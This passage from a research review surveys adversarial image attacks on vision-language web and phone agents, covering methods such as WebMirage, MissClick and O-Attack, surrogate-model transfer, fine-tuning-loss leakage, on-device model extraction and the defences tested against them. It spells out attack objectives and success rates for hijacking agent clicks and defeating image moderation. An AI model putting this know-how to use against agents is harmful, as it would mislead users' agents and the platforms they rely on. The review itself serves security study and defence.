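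| WebMirage | Alters the image to produce whichever command selects the attacker's item | 91.9% |

WebMirage builds many versions of a page by moving the attacker's item between positions of the same kind and changing the products around it. For each version, it recomputes the labels and sets the target to the current label of the attacker's item. On the reloaded page in the phone-case example, the target would become "click 4". No single number is right on every page, so the optimisation has to find a change that makes the model choose the item wherever it appears.

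The attack then narrows the target to the tokens that determine the action. An automated analysis of the agent's source code traces which parts of the model's reply reach the browser command, and the loss covers only those parts. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5. With everything else in WebMirage unchanged, the shorter target raised the average ASR from 70.4% to 91.9%. The optimisation converged after 441 passes on average, whereas with the full reply as the target it had not converged after 1,500.

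That comparison suggests that most of the gain over Chameleon came from varying the pages and updating the labels, while the shorter target added about 21 points. This split is approximate because the two attacks differ in other ways. The comparison also put Chameleon at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues replaced its original target, a web address that means the same thing on every page, with a fixed label that became wrong whenever the items moved. They also halved its ε to 16/255.

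Even so, the agents and tasks were the same in all four rows of the table, so the older attacks had low rates because the attacks were weak, not because the agents were robust.

The 91.9% comes from page arrangements that the attacker used during optimisation. On the public sites, success rates against SeeAct on new arrangements were 1.6 to 4.8 points lower for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and 5.2 to 8.1 points lower for home services, where the thumbnails were smaller. Chameleon never exceeded 12.5% on new arrangements. In a harder test on shopping pages with four suitable products, the researchers changed both the attacker's position and the competing products, and WebMirage still succeeded 80.0% of the time after three position shifts. Rewording the user's request lowered the average success rate from 94.1% to 89.8%.

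When the altered image was irrelevant to what the user wanted, agents selected it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. A seller using such a photo would therefore not be exposed by agents selecting it whatever the user asked for.

The researchers also let SeeAct continue to the end of each task. It selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of runs, and in 86.9% it went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider. Of the 265 runs that stopped between selection and completion, 115 ended at a login requirement, 84 at a pop-up and 41 because of a network problem. Only 25 failed because the agent changed course. A customer's own agent might already be logged in, which would remove the most common barrier.

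For ethical reasons, the researchers never uploaded an altered image to a live site in the public-site tests. They used a controlled browser to swap the image into the page locally, so it did not go through any resizing or compression the site applies to uploads.

### How far WebMirage's images transfer

Han and colleagues then tried images computed on one model against other models, without further optimisation:

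| Image computed on | Tested on | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| **Same lineage** | | |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| **Different family** | | |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.6 | 15% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-v1.5 | 4.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
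| LLaVA-v1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |

Models in the same lineage are versions or close relatives that mostly share the component that processes images, so an attacker who has the weights of one version may not need those of the next. Across families, the images made the attacker's command more likely on every model tested, reducing its loss by 31.6% to 70.0%, but usually not enough to change what the browser did. All ten target models have downloadable weights, including Mini-Gemini, which is not one of Google's Gemini models.

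Chameleon's transfer results followed the same pattern at lower rates. On one of the sites, images computed on Qwen2-VL succeeded 14.1% of the time against OS-Atlas, a model built from Qwen2-VL, and images computed on OS-Atlas succeeded 19.2% of the time against Qwen2-VL. Every transfer to or from LLaVA, an unrelated model, scored 0%.

### Defences and their cost

Han and colleagues tested defences that clean up images and others that watch the agent. Clean accuracy, the share of tasks the agent still completes without an attack, starts at 100% because of how the researchers selected the tasks.

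| Defence | Clean accuracy | WebMirage ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel, which looks for injected instructions in text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency Check, which compares separate captions of the images with the agent's reading | 92.5% | 90.5% |
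| WebGuard, which rates the risk of each proposed action | 100.0% | 91.9% |

The agent-level defences had little to detect, because the image contained no written instruction and clicking on a product is normal for a shopping agent. Blur did not reduce clean accuracy, but most attacks still worked.

The researchers also designed a defence specifically against WebMirage, replacing simple labels such as "A" with random six-character codes. On shopping tasks, the ASR fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 15.9%. The ASR fell mostly because the agents could hardly use the codes. Training models to handle such codes might restore their accuracy, but nobody yet knows whether the defence would still work after that training.

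How strong a defence looks depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Random noise of up to 8/255 barely affected WebMirage, but it cut Chameleon's success on one social-media site from 60.8% to 11.8% for LLaVA and from 26.4% to 1.1% for OS-Atlas. The models and tasks differed, but testing the noise only against Chameleon would have overstated its strength as a defence. Neither team optimised its images to survive the noise. JPEG compression substantially weakened Seip and Hein's attack at first, but they recovered much of the loss by including compression in the optimisation.

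### MissClick and models that output coordinates

Changing labels are not a problem for MissClick, Ran and Zhao's attack on OS-Atlas and UGround, because both models write the click position as digits.

For an untargeted attack, MissClick calculates the model's average predicted position, weighting each possible digit by its probability, and pushes that average away from the correct button. This works badly for a targeted attack, because the average can match the target while the most probable digit does not. If the attacker wants the first digit to be 5, and the model gives 1 a probability of 48%, 8 a probability of 16% and 9 a probability of 36%, the average is exactly 5, but the model will write 1. Steering the average towards the target redirected only 15.7% of clicks on OS-Atlas and 27.6% on UGround. MissClick's targeted version therefore raises the probability of each digit of the target's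 coordinates.

| Model and goal | Desktop | Web | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, miss the correct button | 85.4% | 79.8% | 64.7% |
| OS-Atlas, hit the attacker's region | 54.6% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| UGround, miss the correct button | 78.3% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| UGround, hit the attacker's region | 59.0% | 59.5% | 66.8% |

These rates were measured at ε = 16/255, only on screens where the model had clicked correctly before the attack. Every reply to MissClick's images contained valid coordinates, so no success was due to a garbled answer.

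Besides the model's weights, MissClick's attacker needs control of the entire screenshot and must fit each change to one known screen and instruction. WebMirage assumes far less at test time. The phone results therefore show that small pixel changes can move these models' clicks, but not that a seller or advertiser could make such changes.

Untargeted attacks transferred better between the two models than targeted ones, succeeding 17.0% of the time from OS-Atlas to UGround and 38.6% in the other direction. The attack that works best on a known model does not always transfer best. A cruder method that only disturbed the model's internal representation of the image succeeded 54.7% of the time from UGround to OS-Atlas, but only 42.2% on UGround itself.

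### Small open models and closed agents

All these attacks were computed on fairly small open-weight models. WebMirage's six models date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the five used on public sites have 4 to 34 billion parameters. Chameleon's target models have 7 or 13 billion parameters, and MissClick's have 7 billion.

The models' age alone does not explain the high success rates. Seip and Hein attacked four newer open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-8B, GLM-4.6V-Flash, Kimi-VL-A3B and EvoCUA-8B, with ε at only 8/255. Each agent had to choose one of five products in a mock web shop, and the attacker controlled one product's photo but not its position. The researchers altered the photo to draw a larger share of the model's visual attention, rather than to produce a target text, which avoids the problem of labels and coordinates that change.

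The models chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time when its photo was altered, compared with 20.7% when the photo was clean. The rate was 61.1% when the attack optimised for a target text, and 35.5% when "Choose this product" was printed on the photo. On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, the rate was lower, at 50.5% with altered photos and 11.2% with clean ones. Qwen3-VL still chose the attacker's listing 89.4% of the time on that site, compared with 25.5% for GLM-4.6V.

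Companies that build agents on open-weight models inherit much of this weakness. Seip and Hein tested their images on four models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL or GLM-4.6V. On three of them, the attack's success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the rate on the original model. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell to between 35.0% and 57.8%, depending on the agent's instructions, but remained well above the clean rate.

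To test closed models, the researchers computed images using three open-weight models at once and tried them on two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 nano. The agents chose the attacker's product about as often as they did with clean photos. Success rates above 80% on models the attacker could download were therefore almost useless for predicting the rate on closed models.

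The failure does not show that the closed models are robust either, because attacking them with an image computed on other models is a weak test. A stronger test would use the closed models' own gradients, which only the companies holding the weights can compute.

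## How often attackers have the access that gradients need

Seip and Hein's images failed on closed models, but an attacker attacking an agent built on a downloadable VLM would not need them to transfer. How often attackers have white-box access depends on which models and components deployed agents run, where the weights are stored and what providers reveal through their interfaces.

### Agents built on open-weight models

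Most of the best-known agents run on closed models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, whose weights outsiders cannot download.

That sample leans towards large companies. A product qualified if it attracted heavy public interest, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognised group of leading AI companies. The index left out agents that companies build for internal use, and only five of the 30 were mainly browser or device agents. Staufer and colleagues caution that smaller agents may follow different patterns.

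Developers of smaller agents also have less reason now to avoid open models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about three to six months behind closed ones on the most demanding agent benchmarks as of mid-2026. A developer who would have been satisfied with the best closed model from six months earlier can therefore probably use an open one. The estimate is based on benchmarks of programming and command-line work, so the gap may be different for agents that operate screens.

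The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. Through April 2026, open-weight models received only about 15% of the money spent there, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Their share of tokens was roughly three times as large, which implies about 45%. The token share is more relevant here because an attacker gains from each task an agent performs, however little the developer paid for it.

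Agents account for much of this traffic. Responses that ended with the model calling an external tool made up 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*). However, OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its customers chose a service that makes switching models easy, so they may use open models more than other developers do. Much of the traffic is also for programming. None of these figures covers GUI agents separately, so the share of them that run on open-weight models is unknown.

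An attacker also has to find out which model an agent uses. That is usually a single model, since only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more in the latest month that *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers. The attacker may not need to know the exact version, because WebMirage's images mostly kept working on models closely related to the one they were computed on.

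### Open components inside closed services

A provider can keep its main model secret and still rely on a smaller model that anyone can download. MobileAgent did this with its OCR models, and Wu and colleagues attacked agents through a captioning model. Attackers can get similar access to screen parsers and image encoders (the part of a VLM that turns pixels into numbers the language model can use) if the developer took them from a public source.

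Gmail's malware detection is a documented case from outside the field of agents. It used Magika, a small neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right specialised scanner. Google had published the Magika weights that Gmail used, but the rest of the detection system was closed. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, therefore had white-box access to one component of a service used by the public.

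The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes per file, without breaking the files. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through the real service to a second account of their own, and it arrived. This was a single demonstration under conditions chosen to avoid some of Gmail's other checks, so it shows that such an attack was possible but not how often it would work. Google has since deployed a modified model that transforms each file with a secret key before classifying it. An attacker with large computing resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against this version.

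An agent can have the same weakness only if the open component influences what the agent does, as OCR did in early mobile agents. If an agent gives the screenshot directly to a VLM with a public image encoder, the attacker can compute how to change the encoder's output but still has to guess how the closed part of the model will respond.

### Models stored on phones

An app that runs a model on the phone has to deliver the weights to every user. An attacker can install the app on their own phone, extract the model, compute an attack and use it against other people's phones without compromising those phones first. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) describes this risk.

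*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) found that most of the models in such apps were unprotected. A larger study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), examined 46,753 popular Android apps from the US and China and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all.

Encryption often failed too, because an app has to decrypt its model in memory before using it. Sun and colleagues report using fairly simple tools to extract models from 66% of the apps that encrypted them. That figure probably covers only the apps they managed to run, since they also report that the 18 distinct models they extracted were used in 347 apps, or 43% of all apps with protected models. Because apps share models, extracting one model can expose many apps.

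Protection had not clearly improved a few years later. In *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models. They could read 48.81% of these directly from the app's files. About 3,000 distinct models remained after they removed duplicates, and 33.83% of those were unprotected. The lower figure suggests that developers reused unprotected models more often than protected ones. According to *THEMIS* (2025), models go unprotected partly because many app developers know little about model theft.

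Nayan and colleagues had much less success with encrypted models. They tried Sun and colleagues' extraction tool on ten and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before running the model. A determined attacker could overcome some of these obstacles. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that a more automated tool, DeMistify, got 82.73% of the models it was tested on to run outside their original apps. Extraction rates therefore depend heavily on the tool and on how much effort the attacker puts into each app.

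Even an attacker who has extracted a model may not be able to compute gradients immediately, because mobile software usually packages models in a form that can produce outputs but cannot run backpropagation. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, a review by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes tools that convert such models back into a form that supports it. The review also describes an attack that recovers weights hidden in a phone's trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor. The attack works by comparing the disguised weights outside that area with the weights of the public model the developer started from.

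Most of these studies predate on-device agents. The models that Sun and colleagues extracted mainly recognised faces, checked identity cards or detected malware, and most phone agents run their VLM in the cloud. The figures are therefore more relevant to an agent's helper models than to the VLM that chooses its actions. When an agent runs entirely on the phone, its developer may well use a model designed for phones, such as the small versions of Google's Gemma 4, and the attacker can download the same weights.

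Huang and colleagues argue that having a copy of the AI model on a phone is not enough to exploit the phone. The attacker must also control the model's input, which they consider a strong assumption because users normally choose the input themselves, for instance by pointing the camera at something. This objection is weaker for GUI agents, which routinely process product photos, posts and web pages supplied by strangers.

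### Partial signals from commercial services

Attackers can get useful information from a closed model without its weights. The most direct kind is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, which they can use in a score-based attack.

Providers have restricted access to token probabilities. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 a few services, such as Cohere, still returned probabilities for every token, while OpenAI returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens and other providers returned none. A short list helps little at the start of an attack, because the token the attacker wants is usually too unlikely to appear on it.

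Labunets and colleagues found another source of the same information in Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini, which trained the existing model further on a customer's own examples. The service reported the training loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to the desired answer. The researchers chose settings under which training barely changed the model, so they could treat the loss as a measurement of the original model. This gave them grey-box access, but not gradients.

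They used the losses to strengthen written instructions hidden in documents, code and web pages that a user might ask the model to process. The search added short strings of tokens before and after each instruction. An attempt succeeded only if the model followed the instruction without revealing that it had been manipulated. As a control, the researchers ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. The tests used 40 examples from a public benchmark and models from 2024:

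| Target model | Original instruction | Search using random numbers | Search using reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The random search also helped because the researchers kept the best result from many attempts on each example. The losses added about 21 percentage points on both models. They added only 3.5 points when the researchers tried the strings on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, where strings computed on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded 89.0% of the time and strings from the random search succeeded 85.5% of the time.

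The attack was cheap but slow. Each example needed 90 fine-tuning jobs, which took about 15 hours in total for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. Google ruled out the very small training steps the attack relied on and required at least four examples in each batch, so that customers could no longer match a reported loss to a single input. OpenAI had started enforcing a larger minimum step size in about January 2025. The researchers had not reported anything to OpenAI and did not know why it made the change. They could not check whether Google's enterprise service, Vertex AI, had changed.

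Google has since restricted the route that the study describes. The attack used readable instructions and strings of text, and the fine-tuning service accepted only text, so the results do not show that an attacker could have used it to optimise an image. They do show that a feature built for ordinary customers can expose a closed model. A provider can withdraw such access within months, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

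### The argument over white-box testing

Companies can test their own models with gradient-based attacks even if outsiders don't have the access to compute gradients. Security researchers disagree about how seriously to take the results of these tests.

Supporters of white-box testing argue that security should not depend on secrecy. Cryptographers have followed a version of this rule since the 1880s, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should be secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. On this view, a company that relies on keeping its agent's weights secret will have to deal with the agent's weaknesses if the weights leak.

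Evidence from Gmail partly supports this argument. Nasr and colleagues tested what would happen if Google kept Magika's design public but used a privately retrained copy. The success rate of an attack that changed ten bytes fell from 90% to 35%, but attackers could recover much of that loss by training more models of their own. The fix Google deployed also depends on a secret, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system could still defeat it.

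Supporters also point out that weights can leak. The phone studies show how easily this happens once a company distributes a model to its users. This report has less evidence about models that stay on a provider's servers, so the risk of a leak is harder to estimate for the closed models behind most prominent agents.

A third argument is that a defender needs to know the worst case. Weaker tests can miss it, as the results for random noise against Chameleon and WebMirage showed. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* therefore urges developers to use white-box methods to assess models that run on phones.

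Critics reply that a worst case is little help in judging how likely an attack is or where a company should spend its effort. Nasr and colleagues cite the saying that real attackers don't compute gradients, and note that criminals are known to have caused harm with such attacks in very few cases. The usual explanation is that an easier method is nearly always available. They consider Gmail an exception, because fooling one small public model was easier than fooling the specialised malware scanners behind it.

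Which attack a company should deal with first depends on how many attackers have the model's weights. Suppose a company finds in tests that altered pixels hijack its agent 90% of the time when the attacker has the weights, while readable instructions, which anyone can write, work 10% of the time. If 1,000 people attack the agent and only two have the weights, the pixels produce about two successes and the instructions about 100, so the company should deal with the instructions first. If it then moves the agent to an open-weight model and 200 of the 1,000 attackers use altered pixels, the pixels produce 180 successes and the instructions 80. The company should now deal with the pixels first, although their success rate with the weights is still 90%.

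A white-box success rate should not set priorities by itself, as the critics say, but without that test the company in the example would not have known that changing models would make its agent so much easier to attack. As a practical standard, Nasr and colleagues propose that defences should make the component hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. For an agent built on an open-weight VLM, meeting that standard requires white-box testing, because any outsider can download the model and run the same attack.

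## Attacks computed on a substitute model

Most prominent agents run on closed models, so an attacker who wants to use gradients has to compute the altered image on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Success seems to depend largely on whether the attacker wants the model to misread a picture or to write particular words. Aichberger and colleagues' patches never made a VLM write the malicious command if they hadn't been optimized on that VLM, but in about three quarters of attempts, newer images lead current commercial models to describe a scene that isn't there.

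### Why an altered image can work on a different model

A VLM's image encoder produces numbers called features. In a typical VLM, a small network called the projector then converts them into a form the language model accepts.

Encoders from different developers learn from similar pictures and captions, and all of them must learn to tell an elephant from an ostrich. A pixel change that adds the features one encoder associates with elephants may therefore also add features that another encoder associates with elephants.

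Attackers often use CLIP, a family of open encoders, as the surrogate. Each CLIP model pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the whole picture or sentence. An attacker can therefore compare embeddings to calculate how close a photo is to another photo or to a description.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared features directly. They passed 1,000 captioned photos through two CLIP models and two open VLMs, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, and compared the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares which pictures each model treats as alike, so two models can score highly even if they represent each picture with different numbers. The late layers of the CLIP encoders resembled those of the VLMs' encoders, though the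 closest match was not always between the final layers.

Two models can behave alike without having similar numbers inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, considered two simple networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently. Any change to the input that fools one network must fool the other. A change made directly to the first network's internal numbers has no such guarantee. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first, the average share of the effect that carries over, ignoring its direction, is about

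√( 2 / (πH) )

where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction. The chance that even a tenth of it carries over is below three in a billion.

No two real models give the same output for every input, so a pixel change computed on a substitute model does not always work on the target. The attacker must find a change that relies on what many models have in common.

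### The objective and its terms

The attacker usually starts with two pictures: its own image x and a target image x_t, which shows what the model should report. In *M-Attack*, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced, the objective is equivalent to this:

maximise over δ: average over j of cos( f_j( A(x + δ) ), f_j( B(x_t) ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

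- δ is the change to the attacker's image, and ε caps it as before.
- f_j is the image encoder of surrogate number j, which turns a picture into an embedding.
- cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
- A and B cut a random piece out of each picture and enlarge it to full size. The attack draws new pieces at every step.
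- The average runs over all the surrogates, so the change has to work on several encoders together.

The formula contains no target text and no language model, so the attacker needs gradients only through the encoders, which are much smaller than a full VLM.

Random cropping and the use of several surrogates both guard against overfitting, in which the alteration to an image exploits a quirk of one model. When Li and colleagues matched whole images without cropping, the altered images came closest to the target on the surrogates but succeeded least often against commercial models. Cropping forces many parts of the image to carry some of the target's content. Cropping the attacker's image mattered a great deal, while cropping the target image mattered very little. Using one surrogate instead of three reduced success by 40%.

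A written description can replace the target image. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, used this objective, with the same cap on δ:

maximise over δ: sum over j of [ cos( f_j(x + δ), g_j(z) ) − cos( f_j(x + δ), g_j(z⁻) ) ]

g_j is the text encoder paired with f_j. The text z describes what the attacker wants the model to see, and z⁻ describes what the attacker wants to suppress. A seller whose phone case is black could use "a red phone case" for z and "a black phone case" for z⁻. The first term then pulls the image towards the red description, and the second pushes it away from the black one.

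To measure how much each part of the attack contributed, Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4V, OpenAI's model from 2023, described the altered images as intended. It did so for 71% of images when the attack used four CLIP encoders and both texts. Leaving out z⁻ reduced this to 46%, and using a single encoder reduced it to 9–31%, depending on the encoder. Computing the change at a lower resolution also helped. The researchers think this is because a larger image leaves more room for changes that work only on CLIP.

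The latest of these methods, Nie and colleagues' O-Attack, uses both a target image and captions, and penalizes variance in similarity across the surrogates. Suppose one altered image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the target on two surrogates, while another has 0.6 on both. The averages are equal, but the variance is 0.09 for the first and zero for the second, so O-Attack scores the second higher. The method also matches features from several late layers instead of only the last one, and randomly switches off parts of the surrogates during the computation so that the change to the image cannot depend on any one part.

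These additions raised the success rate on six commercial models. M-Attack succeeded 39.7% of the time, a version of O-Attack with only the disagreement penalty reached 59.8%, and the full O-Attack reached 81.4%.

### From a false caption to a hijacked agent

Wu and colleagues tested surrogate attacks on working agents. They wrote 200 attack tasks involving classified advertisements, a discussion forum and a shop in VisualWebArena, the test environment that Han and colleagues also used. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site who could alter one of their own images, with ε at 16/256. The image filled less than 5% of the screenshot. Some attacks aimed to mislead the agent about a product's colour or price, and others aimed to make it take an action, such as putting the attacker's product in the basket. A script then checked the final state of the site or the agent's answer.

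These are the results for GPT-4o, the version of May 2024:

| How the agent gets its information | What the attacker uses | Captions that served the attacker's goal | Attacks that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and page text | Readable text in a listing | Not applicable | 40% |
| Screenshot, page text and captions from a public model | Altered image, computed with the captioning model's weights | 92% | 31% |
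| Screenshot, page text and captions from GPT-4o itself | Altered image, computed on CLIP | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot and page text, no captions | Altered image, computed on CLIP | Not applicable | 10% |

The third row shows where a transferred attack can fail. GPT-4o wrote a caption that served the attacker in 76 of the 200 tasks. In the other 124, the change that had worked on CLIP did not have the intended effect on GPT-4o. Even with the false caption in its input, the agent reached the attacker's goal in only 38 tasks, or 19% of the total. The agent also had the screenshot, the listing's text and the user's request, any of which could outweigh the caption. Measuring only the captions would have given a success rate of 38%, twice the agent's rate.

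Without captions, GPT-4o processes the product photo only as a small part of a large screenshot. The altered pixels have to change how it interprets that part, and the success rate falls to 10%.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. Every task started on a page that contained the altered image, so the success rates leave out agents that never encounter it. The researchers also chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack. But they describe their attacks as a lower bound on the risk, since a better method could raise the success rates of all the attacks computed on CLIP.

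Using a second model to check an agent's work can lower or raise an attack's success rate. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator that checks whether the agent has achieved the user's goal and has it try again if not. Without the evaluator, the attack had succeeded 31% of the time against the agent using the public captioning model. The rate fell to 25% when the evaluator received clean captions. It rose to 36% when the evaluator received the same false captions as the agent, because the evaluator approved more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones. The pattern was similar for an agent that compares several possible actions before choosing. The attack succeeded 26% of the time when the component that scores the actions received clean captions and 38% when it did not.

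The most effective defence was to have GPT-4o caption each image separately and override the public model's caption when the two disagreed. The attack on the captioning model then almost never succeeded. However, the defence required many extra calls to GPT-4o, since most pages in the test had more than ten images. Attackers can also target GPT-4o's own captions instead, which the CLIP attack could corrupt in 38% of tasks.

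### The size of the image on the screen

Wu and colleagues ran a simpler test to find out why so few attacks succeeded without captions. They placed one altered image and three ordinary ones on a blank background and asked the model to choose the first image that matched the attacker's description. They varied the resolution of each image and of the whole picture, and in half the tests they added text describing what the altered image really showed.

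| Image size / screenshot size, in pixels | Success without the true description | Success with the true description |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Attacks worked better with larger images, and an accurate description nearby weakened all of them. With the description present, a 256-pixel image in the large screenshot worked better than a 128-pixel image in the small one, although it took up a smaller share of the screen. The number of pixels that carry the change therefore seems to matter as well as the share of the screen they fill.

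Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be more vulnerable for this reason, and phone apps do often show one large photo at a time. However, the researchers tested only websites, and shopping apps normally print a product's name next to its picture, which would make the attack harder.

### From M-Attack to O-Attack

Transfer to commercial VLMs has improved quickly since Wu and colleagues' study, but most of this research tests image captioning rather than agents. The researchers alter a whole picture, send it to the model, and compare the model's caption with its caption for the target picture. Another language model scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as successful if the score passes a threshold.

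Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that M-Attack, with a threshold of 0.3 and ε at 16/255, succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5. Models that reason before answering were about as vulnerable. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7, compared with 37% on the ordinary version. They suggest that the extra reasoning happens only in text, after the same visual components have misread the picture.

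A stricter measure gave much lower rates. The researchers labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the model's description. When they used M-Attack on GPT-4o, the description matched at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures, more than half for 54%, and all of them for only 13%.

Those models are now old. In 2026, Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten newer models that they class as commercial, using a stricter threshold of 0.5. On their scale, a score above 0.5 means that both captions have the same main subject, even if details are missing. M-Attack averaged 36.2%, FOA-Attack 44.0% and O-Attack 77.1%. FOA-Attack is M-Attack's successor and also matches the features of small patches within the two pictures. All three used the same CLIP surrogates and an ε of 16/255.

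On six of the ten models, the researchers also tried smaller changes:

| Attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| FOA-Attack | 14.7% | 34.3% | 46.2% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 33.2% | 55.7% | 69.2% |
| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

O-Attack at half the usual ε therefore did better than M-Attack at the full value. At 16/255, its success rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack's rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4, but the threshold also changed, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become more robust.

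The label "frontier commercial" is too generous for some of the targets. The Gemini model was 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap version. Four of the ten, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have downloadable weights, although the attack did not use them. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite had the lowest rate in the study, 49.2%. It was in a second group of 14 models that averaged 81.7%.

O-Attack also needs little compute. It took about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card, whereas Aichberger and colleagues needed tens of thousands of steps on much larger hardware to make a patch work on many screens.

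When Nie and colleagues altered a photo of an ostrich to match a picture of people riding an elephant, every model whose answer they show described an elephant with riders. Other altered images led models to mix the two pictures. When the researchers altered a photo of a motorboat to match sheep in a field, several models reported sheep inside a vehicle, with the boat maker's name still visible, and a few called the picture surreal or digitally edited. An agent might treat this as a warning, but the researchers did not test whether it would.

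In two further tests, the false impression affected other tasks. On questions about the original pictures, the average accuracy of six models fell from 60.7% with clean pictures to 16.1% with altered ones. The detection rate for unsafe images fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning did not reliably protect models. In a captioning test on GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

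The moderation test comes closest to a deployed use, because a platform could act on the model's verdict automatically. But none of the tests involved an agent. The models received each picture without a surrounding screen and did not have to take an action. The 77.1% is therefore comparable to the 38% of captions that Wu and colleagues corrupted, rather than to the 19% of tasks they hijacked. It is unknown how much of the improvement since 2024 would carry over to pictures within a screenshot.

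### Images that demand particular answers

Images optimised to control a model's answer have transferred to other models far less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give harmful help it should refuse. They optimised images to raise the probability of specific harmful answers to a range of requests, and tested them on more than 40 open vision-language models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were.

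Every image jailbroke the model it was computed on, usually within 500 steps. Almost none had any effect on other models, even when both models used the same image encoder or the same language model. An image computed on eight vision-language models together worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Attack images transferred only between nearly identical VLMs. The researchers started several VLMs from identical components and trained them on overlapping data. An image computed on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was computed on. Further training of the same model weakened the transfer. An image computed after one pass through the training data gave a score of about 40% on the version trained for three passes, which scored 30% without an attack. Images computed using eight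 close relatives of a target transferred strongly, except to a VLM whose projector had first gone through an extra stage of training.

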